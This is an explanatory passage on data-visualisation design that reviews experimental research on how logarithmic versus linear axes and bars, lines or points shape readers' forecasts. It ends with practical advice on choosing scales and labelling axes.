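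6. Use the same limits and proportions for all charts that readers will compare. If one series is so much larger that the others become flat lines, show each series as a percentage of its starting value, and give all of them the same percentage axis.

7. If the axis is truncated, print the change next to the line in units and as a percentage ("up 5 orders, or 10%"), and add a small version of the chart that starts at zero if the quantity has a meaningful zero.

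## Choosing a linear or a logarithmic scale

All the axes in the previous section were linear. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. The height of a value y follows the earlier formula, with logarithms in place of the values:

height = H × (log y − log minimum) / (log maximum − log minimum)

Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 cases and the total doubles every week. The table shows the total's height on two plots, each 12 cm tall. One has a linear axis from 0 to 12,000 and the other a logarithmic axis from 10 to 100,000.

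| Week | Total cases | Height, linear | Height, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 4 | 160 | 0.16 cm | 3.6 cm |
| 6 | 640 | 0.64 cm | 5.4 cm |
| 7 | 1,280 | 1.28 cm | 6.3 cm |
| 10 | 10,240 | 10.24 cm | 9.0 cm |

The line stays almost flat along the bottom of the linear plot for the first six weeks. On the logarithmic plot, it climbs 0.9 cm every week, and its slope shows the growth rate. If a reader in week 7 extends the last week's segment with a ruler, they will forecast 3,200 cases for week 10 on the linear plot and the correct 10,240 on the logarithmic one.

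Now suppose the outbreak slows after week 7 and adds 640 cases every week. The linear plot shows a straight line. On the logarithmic plot, the line's weekly rise shrinks from 0.9 cm to 0.5, 0.4 and then 0.3 cm. This flattening is accurate because percentage growth is falling, but a reader who mistakes the scale for a linear one will think the outbreak is nearly over.

### Misreading the ticks

A common mistake with a logarithmic axis is to read it as linear between two labels. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is √(100 × 1,000), or about 316, but a reader who makes this mistake will read it as 550. *Lost in Magnitudes* (Batziakoudi, Rey and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in cognitive psychology showing that people often make this mistake, especially with values above a million. The mistake fits the way people talk about large numbers, counting evenly from 1 million to 999 million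 and then changing to a new word.

A reader who treats a logarithmic scale as linear between two labelled values always gets an answer that is too high. A quarter of the way from 100 to 1,000, they read 325 instead of 178, and three-quarters of the way up, 775 instead of 562. The error is largest about a third of the way up, at 86%.

Small errors in position also matter more on a logarithmic scale, because they multiply the value. In week 10 of the outbreak, when the correct value is 10,240 cases, a mark 3 mm too high represents 10,540 cases on the linear plot and about 12,900 on the logarithmic one. These errors don't cancel out in an average. If two readers' marks are equally far from the correct height, one a doubling too low and the other a doubling too high, their forecasts are 5,120 and 20,480. The average is 12,800, which is 25% too high. The median is therefore a fairer summary of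 forecasts from logarithmic charts.

### Forecasting deaths in April 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, millions of newspaper readers saw logarithmic charts. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) argue in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* that the media should use a linear scale, at least by default. In April 2020 they showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of the country's total COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

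Participants had to say whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. In the linear group 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the logarithmic group. On a similar question about an invented infection, the article's regression results imply that 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group were right. People who guessed would have scored well above 10%, so the logarithmic group must have misread the chart in a consistent way. They probably mistook the steeper part of the line for the larger increase.

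Participants also forecast total deaths for 25 April, a week ahead. Romano and colleagues report in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) that the average forecast was 71,250 in the logarithmic group and 63,429 in the linear group. The actual total rose from 39,014 on 18 April to 54,256 on 25 April.

The linear group's forecast was closer but still 17% too high, compared with 31% for the logarithmic group. The linear group expected 60% more new deaths during the week than occurred. Romano and colleagues used a standard statistical model to judge which forecasts were reasonable. In their regression results, 41% of the linear group and 30% of the logarithmic group forecast within the model's 95% interval, which ran from 49,203 to 62,559. More than half of the linear group's forecasts fell outside even the 99% interval.

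Romano and colleagues suggest that the higher top of the logarithmic axis acted as an anchor and pulled forecasts upwards. Misreading the axis could have had the same effect. A commenter on their blog post pointed out that the logarithmic axis had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, while the linear axis had one every 10,000. On the linear chart, as Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) noted, readers could clearly see that the last point was at about 40,000. On the logarithmic chart, the total on 18 April lay 59% of the way between the two labels, so someone who read the axis as linear would have taken it for about 63,200. The total on 25 April lay 73% of the way up and would have looked like about 76,100. The group's average forecast falls between those two figures, so people could have continued the line correctly and still named numbers this high. Romano and colleagues did not ask anyone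 to read off the current total, so their data cannot separate this explanation from anchoring.

Ryan and Evers also found, in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, that logarithmic axes made forecasts less accurate, but their evidence is weaker. They asked 266 online workers to forecast coronavirus cases in four real countries, one to ten days ahead. Another 403 did the same for an invented country whose cases followed an exponential formula. The logarithmic axis raised the average absolute error by about 14,000 cases for the real countries and 900 for the invented one. But the tests that Ryan and Evers registered in advance showed no significant difference. They preferred other tests because the planned ones hardly changed or removed extreme answers and had less statistical power.

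Even in the preferred analysis, the logarithmic axis did not significantly shift the average forecast. Ryan and Evers say their measure of error mainly captures scatter, so the axis seems to have made people less consistent rather than more biased. On both scales, most people forecast too low. Overestimates were more common on the logarithmic axis for the real countries but less common for the invented one. Ryan and Evers could not explain this difference.

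### Forecasting fast growth

In laboratory studies, logarithmic axes usually improve forecasts of fast-growing series. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers looked at the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and typed the number of cases they expected on day 30. The study used five epidemics, which grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day, and the correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. Each epidemic appeared on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, with the axis ending at either 1,000 or 10,000.

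For the slowest epidemic, forecasts from logarithmic charts were close to the correct answer. At 31% and 34% growth, people underestimated significantly more on the linear scale, wherever its axis ended. At 36% and 37%, the advantage of the logarithmic scale depended partly on where the linear axis ended. People did clearly worse with the linear chart when its axis ran to 10,000, but about as well as with a logarithmic chart when it ended at 1,000, apart from one comparison at 37%.

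Extending a linear axis from 1,000 to 10,000 shrinks the data to a tenth of their former height, which makes the early growth look flat, while extending a logarithmic axis that starts at 1 shrinks them only to three-quarters. A logarithmic scale is therefore useful when one chart has to compare a new outbreak with an older and much larger one. However, the experiment began with an explanation of logarithmic scales, which gave the volunteers an advantage over most newspaper readers. Each volunteer also saw every epidemic on both scales, so seeing one chart could have influenced their answer to the other.

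Ciccione and colleagues asked 521 participants to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots, with or without noise, on a linear or a logarithmic axis. Some pointed to where the trend would go, and others gave a number. Both groups underestimated noisy exponential growth, so a reluctance to name large numbers cannot be the whole explanation. Using a logarithmic axis or removing the noise reduced the underestimation. People who knew more mathematics also underestimated less.

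Ciccione and colleagues could explain the errors with a model in which people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential curve for a quadratic one. A quadratic curve also bends upwards, but its increases grow by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. In the outbreak above, the last two weekly increases were 320 and 640. A reader who expects the next three to be 960, 1,280 and 1,600 will forecast 5,120 cases for week 10, which is well above the 3,200 from a straight line but only half the true figure. On a logarithmic axis, the exponential curve is straight, so the reader doesn't have to distinguish it from another upward curve.

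Readers can also draw a prediction instead of naming a number. In Robinson (2022), *Human perception of exponentially increasing data displayed on a log scale*, people used a mouse to continue exponential trends. When growth was fast, their drawings were clearly too low on the linear scale and more accurate on the logarithmic one. According to *Graphical Perception in a Pandemic*, a set of slides about this research, the points stopped either halfway or three-quarters of the way across the plot, and the growth rates were 0.1 and 0.23. These rates correspond to growth of about 11% and 26% per unit of time.

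### Reading a chart and predicting from it

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, proposed that the studies conflict because they set different tasks. They expected a linear scale to suit questions about what the chart shows, and a logarithmic scale to suit questions about the future. They tested 95 students in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science. Each student saw one chart of invented daily COVID-19 cases, with a large outbreak in Spain, a similar but later one in the Czech Republic, and a small one in Finland.

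| Question | Correct, linear scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| 2. When did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| 3. How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| 4. Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |
| 5. How many new Czech cases will there be on day 10? | average forecast too low | average forecast too high |

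The first question directly tested whether readers misread the ticks. The point was about halfway between the ticks for 100 and 1,000, and the options included 300 and 500. Among students who saw the logarithmic chart, 62% of the computer science students and 31% of the language students chose 500, although the difference was not significant. On the second question, 52% of those with the logarithmic chart thought two increases were equal because they covered the same distance on the page.

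The logarithmic scale helped students on the fourth question. The Czech and Spanish lines had similar slopes on it, so students could match them without reading the axis. On the linear scale, the Czech line still looked more like Finland's, and students did only slightly better than chance.

The fifth question gives the logarithmic scale much less support. The correct answer was 640 cases. On the linear chart, the language students forecast 282 on average and the computer science students 414. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' regression estimates that forecasts averaged about 756 cases higher on the logarithmic chart, which implies an average of about 1,100. The linear forecasts were therefore about 45% too low and the logarithmic forecasts about 70% too high. Readers who assumed the scale was linear between ticks would have read 640 as only about 825, so something else must also have raised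 the forecasts, perhaps a few very large answers.

This suggests that the effect of a logarithmic scale depends on more than whether people are reading or predicting. The scale helps people judge which way a fast-growing series is heading, but they may lose that advantage when they have to convert a position on the axis into a number. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues note that Ciccione and colleagues also found overestimates on a logarithmic scale when the exponential curve had no noise.

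Robinson's dissertation independently supports this division. In another of its experiments, people used charts of multiplying creatures to estimate the population, how much it had grown and how long it took to double. Robinson concludes that the logic of logarithmic scales is difficult, and that anchoring and rounding make people's estimates of large values less accurate. According to the slides, 300 people completed all three experiments, so the same people drew better forecasts on the logarithmic scale and had trouble reading numbers from it.

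The remaining experiment tested whether people can notice a difference in growth. Participants saw 20 small charts and had to find the one that came from a different growth model (Graphics Group @ ISU, *Do logs work during a pandemic*, 2021). Robinson, Howard and Vanderplas (2022), in *Pandemics, Graphics, and Perception of Log Scales*, report that people found one curve among straight lines more easily than one straight line among curves. The scale mattered little when the curvatures differed a lot, but people generally noticed small differences better on the logarithmic scale.

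However, a chart that helps readers see growth doesn't always help them compare growth rates. Ryan and Evers asked 384 people to rank three countries by how soon their cases would double. People ranked the countries no more accurately with a logarithmic chart than with a linear one, even though the steepest line on a logarithmic chart shows which country's cases should double first.

Scientific training does not prevent these difficulties. In 2018 Menge and colleagues published a survey that tested how well ecologists understood charts with linear and logarithmic axes. According to *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation*, a blog post about the survey, the Ecological Society of America sent it to about 8,000 email addresses, and many of the nearly 1,000 people who replied had misconceptions about logarithms. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues summarise the survey as showing that even professional ecologists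 interpreted charts more accurately when the axes were linear. Menge and colleagues also found that 22% of the papers they examined had at least one logarithmic axis.

### How much the series will grow

Slower growth probably explains part of why the linear group forecast better in Romano and colleagues' experiment. US deaths rose 39% in the week that participants had to forecast, or about 5% a day. In the laboratory epidemics that favoured the logarithmic scale, cases multiplied by at least seven over the ten days of the forecast. The type of task does not explain the linear group's advantage, since both groups had to predict.

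Growth was slowing in both, so the difference is not simply that one epidemic was slowing and the other was steady. Daily growth in the laboratory epidemics fell from 100% at the start to between 22% and 29% by day 30. That was still so fast that extending a straight line on a linear scale would have given predictions that were far too low.

The table shows how far off a reader's prediction will be if they extend the line straight at its current slope. The middle column is for a series that grows exponentially, plotted on a linear scale. The last column is for a series that rises by a constant amount, plotted on a logarithmic scale.

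| Growth over the forecast period | Exponential series, linear scale | Constant increase, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.4 | 5% too low | 7% too high |
| × 2 | 15% too low | 36% too high |
| × 4 | 40% too low | 5 times too high |
| × 7 | 58% too low | 58 times too high |

At a growth factor of 1.4, as in April 2020, extending a straight line works about equally well on either scale. There is almost no underestimation for the logarithmic scale to correct, and readers still have to interpret its ticks. At a factor of seven, the linear scale leads to a large underestimate if growth stays exponential. The last column shows that a logarithmic chart can lead to enormous overestimates if exponential growth is about to stop, because the chart makes that growth easy to extend. If the line has already begun to bend, readers can avoid some of this error by continuing the bend.

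The speed of growth cannot explain all the differences between the experiments' results. Ryan and Evers's invented country followed an exponential formula, yet readers' forecasts for it were still slightly less accurate on the logarithmic scale. The experiments also differed in how much they explained the scale and in whether each person saw one scale or both. No experiment has yet varied the growth factor, the task and the scale together, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

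### Teaching people to read the scale

After the first round of questions, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave the students a two-slide lesson. They explained that each main label on the logarithmic chart was ten times the one before and that the smaller ticks were unevenly spaced. For the linear chart, they encouraged students to notice that outbreaks can differ in size and timing. The students then answered the same questions again, using charts with more labels and gridlines.

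| Question and scale | Language students, before → after | Computer science students, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Value on day 6, logarithmic | 50% → 58% correct | 35% → 89% correct |
| 2. Larger increase, logarithmic | 42% → 73% correct | 42% → 96% correct |
| 3. Change in the gap, logarithmic | 50% → 54% correct | 58% → 89% correct |
| 5. Forecast for day 10, linear (correct answer 640) | 282 → 406 | 414 → 615 |

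On the fourth question, correct answers from the linear chart rose from 61% to 93%, with similar gains in both groups. The computer science students gained more on most of the other questions. At the start they had done no better than the other group but had already felt more confident, so a designer can't rely on readers to notice that they have misunderstood a chart. In Romano and colleagues' experiment, too, people who saw the logarithmic chart were about as confident as those who saw the linear one.

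The lesson came with better labels, and no group simply answered the questions twice, so some of the gain may come from the labels or from a second look at the same data. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also suggest that the lesson may have worked by making students think more carefully.

Explanations in other experiments helped less. Romano and colleagues included a short description of the scale, modelled on those in the *New York Times*, but most of the logarithmic group still answered the reading questions incorrectly. Ryan and Evers showed some participants a video explanation lasting 1 minute 45 seconds. It reduced but did not remove the effect of the logarithmic axis on how fast people thought cases would grow, so a sentence under a chart is unlikely to do better.

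### Worry and support for policies

Ryan and Evers found that an epidemic seemed less serious when it was charted on a logarithmic axis instead of a linear one. In one of their experiments, people rated growth at 5.3 out of 7 on the linear chart and 4.5 on the logarithmic one. The differences were smaller for danger (5.85 against 5.67) and for the need for strong government policies (5.42 against 5.16). The axis made no difference to whether people said they would wear masks and keep their distance. A larger experiment asked 891 people how they would change their present behaviour, and those who saw the logarithmic chart planned smaller increases in mask wearing and distancing.

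These effects also occur when an epidemic is not slowing down. Ryan and Evers compared countries whose lines were nearly straight on a logarithmic scale with countries whose lines were flattening. The logarithmic axis lowered ratings of growth by a similar amount for both groups, but it lowered ratings of danger more when the line was flattening.

In Romano and colleagues' main analysis, people who saw the linear chart were more worried about the health crisis than those who saw the logarithmic one. They also wanted businesses to stay closed for about two weeks longer and were more supportive of a tax to pay for masks. But they were less supportive of closing businesses in the first place, and said they would wear masks less often. Romano and colleagues suggest that the linear curve made the crisis look long, so people saved their masks and doubted that businesses could stay closed. The flatter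 logarithmic curve may have looked like a peak that called for strong but short measures.

These effects may not need an elaborate explanation, because most of them appear only after statistical adjustments. Without the adjustments, the linear group was slightly more worried (p = 0.08), and the groups did not differ significantly on any policy question (p = 0.46 to 0.97). Charts were assigned at random, so the unadjusted comparison is already fair. The adjustments may even have made it less fair, because they included how well people had understood the chart. Few people in the logarithmic group correctly answered the question about the invented infection, so comparing people who gave the same answer means comparing an unusual minority of one group with the majority of the other.

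*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. Respondents saw a linear chart of cases, a logarithmic chart or no chart. Their support for staying at home and the date when they expected people to return to work were essentially the same in all three groups. More than half rated their support for staying at home 10 out of 10, which left little room for a chart to increase it. Sevi and colleagues also suggest that people had already made up their minds or seen plenty of charts on both scales.

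A logarithmic axis seems to make growth look slower, but there is little evidence that this changes people's policy views once they have heard a great deal about the subject. How serious a chart makes a situation look is also a poor guide to the forecasts people will make from it. In Romano and colleagues' experiment, the group that made higher forecasts was, if anything, less worried.

### When to use each scale

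A linear scale is the better default when readers need amounts, such as the number of beds a hospital will need next week or the increase in orders since last year. It also suits forecasts over a period in which the series will stay well short of doubling, which a designer can check by comparing the period with the recent doubling time. At 5% growth a day, a total takes about 14 days to double, so a linear scale is adequate for a one-week forecast. At 26% a day, it doubles in three days, and readers using a linear scale will probably forecast much too low a total for the week ahead.

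A logarithmic scale is more useful when readers have to compare growth rates, spot a change in the rate or project fast growth over several doublings. It also makes series of very different sizes readable on one chart. Designers should use it for an exponential forecast only if there is reason to expect the growth to continue, because a straight line doesn't show when an epidemic will run out of people to infect or a product will run out of customers.

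Bars work poorly on a logarithmic scale because it has no zero, so their relative lengths depend on where the axis starts. If it starts at 1, the bar for 1,000 is one and a half times as long as the bar for 100, and if it starts at 10, it is twice as long. Batziakoudi and colleagues cite the French government's budget, which has amounts ranging from tens of millions to hundreds of billions of euros. On a linear scale the smallest bars are less than a pixel long, and on a logarithmic scale readers struggle to judge ratios. The researchers designed charts that show the power of ten separately from the number it multiplies, and found that these made amounts easier to compare. Such charts are worth considering for very unequal amounts, but the experiment did not test forecasts.

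Showing both scales makes sense when readers need both the amounts and the growth rate. Romano and colleagues recommend that public charts at least do this. They did not test it, both because they wanted larger groups for comparing single charts and because they suspected that readers would rely on the linear one. A designer can make the logarithmic chart harder to ignore by giving each chart a separate purpose, for example by titling the linear one "Total cases" and the logarithmic one "How fast cases are growing". Both should cover the same dates and mark the same latest value, so that readers can see the data are identical.

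### How to label a logarithmic axis

When a logarithmic axis is labelled only at 100, 1,000 and 10,000, readers have to estimate the values in between, and they make mistakes. Adding small unlabelled ticks is not enough, because Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' first chart had them and most students still misread it. It is better to label some values between the powers of ten. The labels 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 are familiar round numbers and are fairly evenly spaced. For a series that grows by doubling, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 may be clearer still, since they are exactly evenly spaced and each is obviously twice the one before. Each label should have a gridline and show the number in full, as "10,000" rather than "10⁴".

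The latest value needs a label next to the line. In Romano and colleagues' chart, "39,014 deaths" beside the last point would have shown readers where the forecast had to start, and someone who had misread that value as 63,000 could have noticed the mistake. If readers have to forecast a number for a future date, the gridlines should continue through the empty part of the plot that covers future dates.

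A logarithmic axis should start close to the smallest value that matters. The rise from 39,014 to 54,256 fills 3% of the height on an axis from 1 to 100,000, but 14% on an axis from 10,000 to 100,000. A logarithmic scale cannot show zeros or negative values, so a series that contains them needs a linear scale or a clear note about what is missing.

The word "logarithmic" in the axis title helps only readers who already know what it means. If each label on the axis is double the one below it, the designer can add a plainer note, such as "Each step up the axis doubles the number of cases". The designer can also print the current doubling time beside the line, such as "doubling every 14 days". Many pandemic charts included sloping guide lines for different doubling times, which let readers compare growth rates without using the ticks. These guides should be faint and labeled so that readers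 don't mistake them for forecasts.

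## Choosing bars, lines or points

After setting the axis, a designer chooses a mark, the shape that represents each value, such as a bar, line or point. This choice can change readers' forecasts even when the numbers are the same.

Most of the evidence comes from eight online experiments in *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2022). Participants had no special training in forecasting and played the part of an adviser to a company. Each saw one chart of the company's sales over the past 50 periods and forecast the next eight by clicking on the chart, which added a new bar, point or piece of line at each click. The pay was small, with bonuses for accuracy in at least the first experiments. The experiments came in pairs, one with rising sales and one with falling sales.

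| Experiment | Trend | Charts compared | People analysed | Forecasts from bars | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | rising | bars, lines, points | 856 | lowest | 3% |
| 1b | falling | bars, lines, points | 783 | lowest | 2.4% |
| 2a | rising | bars and lines, with three levels of shading | 456 | lower | 2.9% |
| 2b | falling | bars and lines, with three levels of shading | 414 | lower | 3.6% |
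| 3a | rising | bars, stepped lines | 567 | lower | 5.7% |
| 3b | falling | bars, stepped lines | 609 | lower | 1.0% |
| 4a | rising | hanging bars, stepped lines | 587 | slightly higher | 0.5% |
| 4b | falling | hanging bars, stepped lines | 572 | no significant difference | 0.2% |

The last column gives generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's forecasts that the type of chart accounts for. These effects are small to medium. With two groups of equal size, 3% corresponds to a gap between the averages of about a third of a standard deviation, and 5.7% to about half. In the two experiments with shading, though, the mark affected forecasts more than the shape of the trend did (straight, speeding up or slowing down).

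### How the experiments narrowed down the cause

When sales were rising, people made the lowest forecasts from bars, higher ones from lines and the highest from points. The gaps grew as people forecast further ahead. Bars might lower forecasts whatever the trend, or they might increase trend damping (the tendency to forecast a shallower trend than the data show), which also lowers forecasts when sales are rising.

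People forecast lower values from bars than from lines or points even when the series is falling. Stronger damping of the trend can't be the cause, because expecting the fall to level off more would make forecasts from bars higher. People damped the trend with all three marks.

Reimers and Harvey also tested whether the colour inside bars explains why people forecast lower from bars than from lines. A solid bar marks the area below a value as important, which could draw attention downwards. They left the area below the data empty, filled it lightly or filled it darkly, for both bars and lines. Shading had no significant overall effect on forecasts, and people forecast lower even from empty bars than from lines with nothing beneath them, so the difference does not require a fill.

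For rising sales, the choice between bars and lines explained 8% of the variation in charts with no fill and 5% in charts with a light fill, but with a dark fill, bars and lines did not differ. A dark area under a line could give it the same effect as a bar. The pattern did not recur with falling sales, though, so it may be due to chance.

A line also shows the slope from each value to the next, while a row of bars shows only heights. To remove this difference, Reimers and Harvey drew stepped lines, which have the flat tops of the bars without the long vertical sides. People still made lower forecasts from bars than from stepped lines. For falling sales, the gap between forecasts was small and appeared only when the series was noisy.

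This left the outline of the bar, which encloses the space below the value but not the space above it. Readers might shorten the bars they add because the enclosed space attracts their attention. Or bars might make people choose positions lower on the page, perhaps because a bar looks like a heavy object that should sink.

Bars that hang from an axis at the top of the chart can distinguish these explanations, because shortening a hanging bar moves its tip up. If readers shorten bars, they should forecast higher from hanging bars than from stepped lines, but if bars sink, readers should still forecast lower. For rising sales, people made slightly higher forecasts from hanging bars, but only when the series had little noise. For falling sales, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

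Reimers and Harvey conclude that readers shorten bars when making predictions. This is the best single explanation of the eight experiments, but it doesn't fit them perfectly. A chart of rising sales with ordinary bars, turned upside down, looks much like a chart of falling sales with hanging bars. If shortening were the only effect, the choice of mark should matter about equally in both cases, but it explained 5.7% of the variation in the first and 0.2% in the second. Perhaps readers also place their predictions closer to the bottom of the page. The two tendencies would add up for ordinary bars and nearly cancel out for hanging ones.

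### Weaknesses of the experiments

Reimers and Harvey removed about 1,500 people as outliers, between 20% and 27% of the eligible participants in each experiment. They wanted to drop people who had clicked carelessly, for example close to the "Next" button. They excluded anyone who made even one of their eight forecasts more than two interquartile ranges above or below the middle half of their group's forecasts, and repeated this until nobody else qualified. When they kept everyone in, people still made lower forecasts from bars, but the effects were substantially weaker.

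The effect also varied with the noise in the series and the shape of the trend, sometimes in combinations that are hard to explain. Most of these complications disappear when the analysis includes everyone, so removing outliers separately from each small group may have created some of them.

The bars in these experiments touched, whereas most published bar charts have wider bars with gaps. All the series were artificial, and the participants knew nothing about the company beyond its sales. Professional forecasters who know the product might be less influenced by whether a chart uses bars, lines or points.

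### Added noise

Bars also led people to add more noise to their forecasts than points did. Reimers and Harvey measured this noise by fitting a smooth curve through each person's eight forecasts and calculating how far the forecasts scattered around it. The difference appeared for both rising and falling sales, but only when the past data were noisy. Lines did not clearly produce less scatter than bars, and in the later experiments, which compared only these two, the scatter was almost the same.

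A row of uneven bars may make fluctuations more noticeable. People may also treat points differently because of what they learned at school. Reimers and Harvey note that British pupils take exams in which they extend the trend in a scatterplot, so they may look for a line when they see a chart of points.

Rewording the question might also help. Reimers and Harvey suggest asking readers to imagine the future playing out a hundred times and to mark the middle of the results. They did not test this wording, but it would make clear that the forecast should not include next month's unpredictable variation.

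### When lower forecasts help

Bars can make the average forecast better or worse, depending on the error readers would make without them. The earlier series stands at 100 and rises by 6 a period. A reader who extends it at only 4 a period forecasts 132 after eight periods instead of 148. If a bar chart lowers that forecast by 5, to 127, the error grows from 16 to 21.

If the series instead falls by 6 a period, it should reach 52, but the same damping leads to a forecast of 68. If bars lower this forecast by 5, to 63, the error shrinks from 16 to 11. Reimers and Harvey found this pattern in their first two experiments, where bars increased the average directional error for rising sales and reduced it for falling sales.

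Bars improve the forecast only if sales keep falling. If sales level off at 70, the damped forecast of 68 is nearly right, and the bar chart forecast of 63 is further off. Forecasts made from bars also scatter more, which can offset some of the gain for an individual forecast.

Reimers and Harvey suggest that bars could also correct optimism. They cite a study in which Fildes and colleagues examined 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where staff adjusted software's statistical forecasts. Upward adjustments improved accuracy much less often than downward ones. A bar chart might discourage unjustified upward adjustments, but nobody in the chart experiments adjusted a statistical forecast.

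Designers can also use this effect to mislead. A fund manager could make readers expect slightly better performance by drawing past returns as a line, and a government could make them expect less crime by drawing crime figures as bars.

### Conflicting results for falling trends

Tumen and Boduroglu (2022), in *Judgmental Time Series Forecasting*, found a different result for falling series. They dropped the sales story, leaving out the title and the vertical axis label, so that readers would have no reason to prefer high or low values. They showed 120 people 12 past values as bars, lines or points, with 40 people for each mark. Each person forecast a rising, a falling and a flat series, one and three periods ahead, using a slider that ran from 0 to 12.

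The table shows how far the forecasts for three periods ahead were from the average of the past values. The trends rose or fell by 0.4 a period, so a forecast that continued the trend would be about 3.4 from that average.

| Trend | Continued trend | Lines | Points | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | about 3.4 | 3.94 | 3.75 | 3.04 |
| Falling | about 3.4 | 3.11 | 3.09 | 2.22 |

Bars brought forecasts closer to the past average, lowering them for the rising series and raising them for the falling series. This is the extra damping that Reimers and Harvey had ruled out. It made forecasts of the falling series less accurate than those from lines or points. For the rising series, accuracy did not differ significantly, probably because people who saw lines or points overshot the trend by about as much as people who saw bars undershot it. The choice of bars, lines or points made no significant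 difference to accuracy one period ahead.

Reimers and Harvey have much more data, with 1,806 people in their three experiments on falling sales with ordinary bars, but the larger sample doesn't settle the matter because the tasks differed. Reimers and Harvey's participants added a bar to the chart. Tumen and Boduroglu's participants moved a slider, so they had no bar to shorten. They also saw three different trends in one session and had only 12 past values to work from.

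Reimers and Harvey expected that typing a forecast instead of clicking on the chart would add scatter but not change the effect of the mark. The slider study gives some reason to doubt this. An experiment that varied only the way of answering could resolve the conflict. Until then, using bars to correct forecasts of a falling series is risky because they might push the forecasts in the wrong direction.

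Tumen and Boduroglu also question a result from finance. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2019) found that people tended to continue the trend when they forecast share prices, but predicted a move back towards the average when they forecast the returns on the same investments. They attributed the difference to how the question was framed, but their participants saw prices as lines and returns as bars, so the chart type may explain part of it.

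### Lines and the last value

When values are independent and have no trend, people make forecasts that are too close to the last value. Theocharis, Smith and Harvey (2019) found that this error is larger with lines than with points, according to Reimers and Harvey.

Theocharis and her colleagues used real yearly counts of Atlantic hurricanes, which had no significant trend and almost no correlation from one year to the next. In their first experiment, 60 students saw 30 years of data at a time and forecast the next five. Students who saw lines placed their forecast for the first year closer to the last count than students who saw points did. Those who saw points forecast the first two years more accurately, but their advantage over all five years was only borderline significant. When asked about their strategy, 18 of the 30 students who saw lines mentioned following the most recent pattern,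 compared with 8 of the 30 who saw points.

In the next experiment, 80 students gave a whole probability distribution by dividing an imaginary £100 among the possible numbers of hurricanes in the coming year, putting more money on the likelier ones. They did this for two charts of 30 yearly values that differed only in the last year, which had nine hurricanes in one chart and 15 in the other. Students who saw lines bet much more on high numbers after the 15-hurricane year. Those who saw points made similar bets on both charts, as they should have, because one unusual year hardly changed the record.

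In the last experiment, another 60 students drew 70% prediction intervals for the future counts. On average, the ranges were too narrow by 1.25 hurricanes with lines and by only 0.12 with points, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers think people start from the last value and move too little in each direction, and that a line makes that value influence them more. But individual errors varied more with points than with lines, so some ranges that were too wide must have offset others that were too narrow.

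When neighbouring values are correlated, some pull towards the last value is right. If their correlation is r, the best forecast for the next period is:

forecast = average + r × (last value − average)

Suppose a series has an average of 100 and its last value is 120. If r is the correlation between successive values, the best forecast of the next value is 100 when r = 0, 110 when r = 0.5 and 118 when r = 0.9. Someone who always forecasts 110 is too high when r = 0 and too low when r = 0.9. Earlier work by Reimers and Harvey found errors in these directions, with people forecasting as if weak correlations were stronger and strong ones weaker. A line might therefore improve forecasts of a strongly correlated series, but the hurricane experiments could not test this.

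Tumen and Boduroglu found no extra pull towards the last value with lines, even for their flat series. But their experiment was not well suited to detecting one, because they fixed the last value only 0.35 above or below the underlying trend, on a scale from 0 to 12. Moving a forecast all the way to that value would hardly have changed it. The hurricane counts, by contrast, often ended far from their average.

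### What readers see inside a bar

A leading explanation for lower forecasts from bars is the within-the-bar bias, the tendency to judge a value inside a bar as more likely than one the same distance above the bar's tip. Newman and Scholl (2012) discovered it using bars that showed the average of a sample. If the average is 100 and the data are symmetrical, values of 90 and 110 are equally likely, but people rated the value inside the bar as more likely.

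Kerns and Wilmer (2021) proposed that much of this comes from a minority who misunderstand the chart. They asked people to draw the individual data points that might lie behind a bar, and about one in five put nearly all of them inside it. These people mistook the bar's tip for the upper limit of the data, which is known as the bar-tip error. The error is understandable because many bar charts show counts. A bar for 100 customers contains all the customers, but a bar for an average of 100 has data on both sides of its tip.

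The bar-tip error, which most readers don't make, explains only part of the bias. In *Perception of means in bar charts*, Reimann excluded everyone who made the error, and the remaining participants still rated values inside the bar as more likely. Explaining that data could lie on both sides of the tip reduced the bias only slightly.

A third misreading is to assume that values are about equally frequent across the data's entire range. *The Uniformity Fallacy* reports that one in three viewers of such charts assumed this. In many real samples, values bunch around the average, so a reader who assumes otherwise will overestimate how common extreme values are.

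These findings apply to sales forecasts only by analogy. In a chart of past sales, each bar shows one total instead of the average of a sample, so a reader isn't wrong to treat the tip as the limit. The within-the-bar bias could still affect forecasts indirectly. A reader might imagine the next bar at the height the trend suggests, then find values inside that bar more plausible than values above it.

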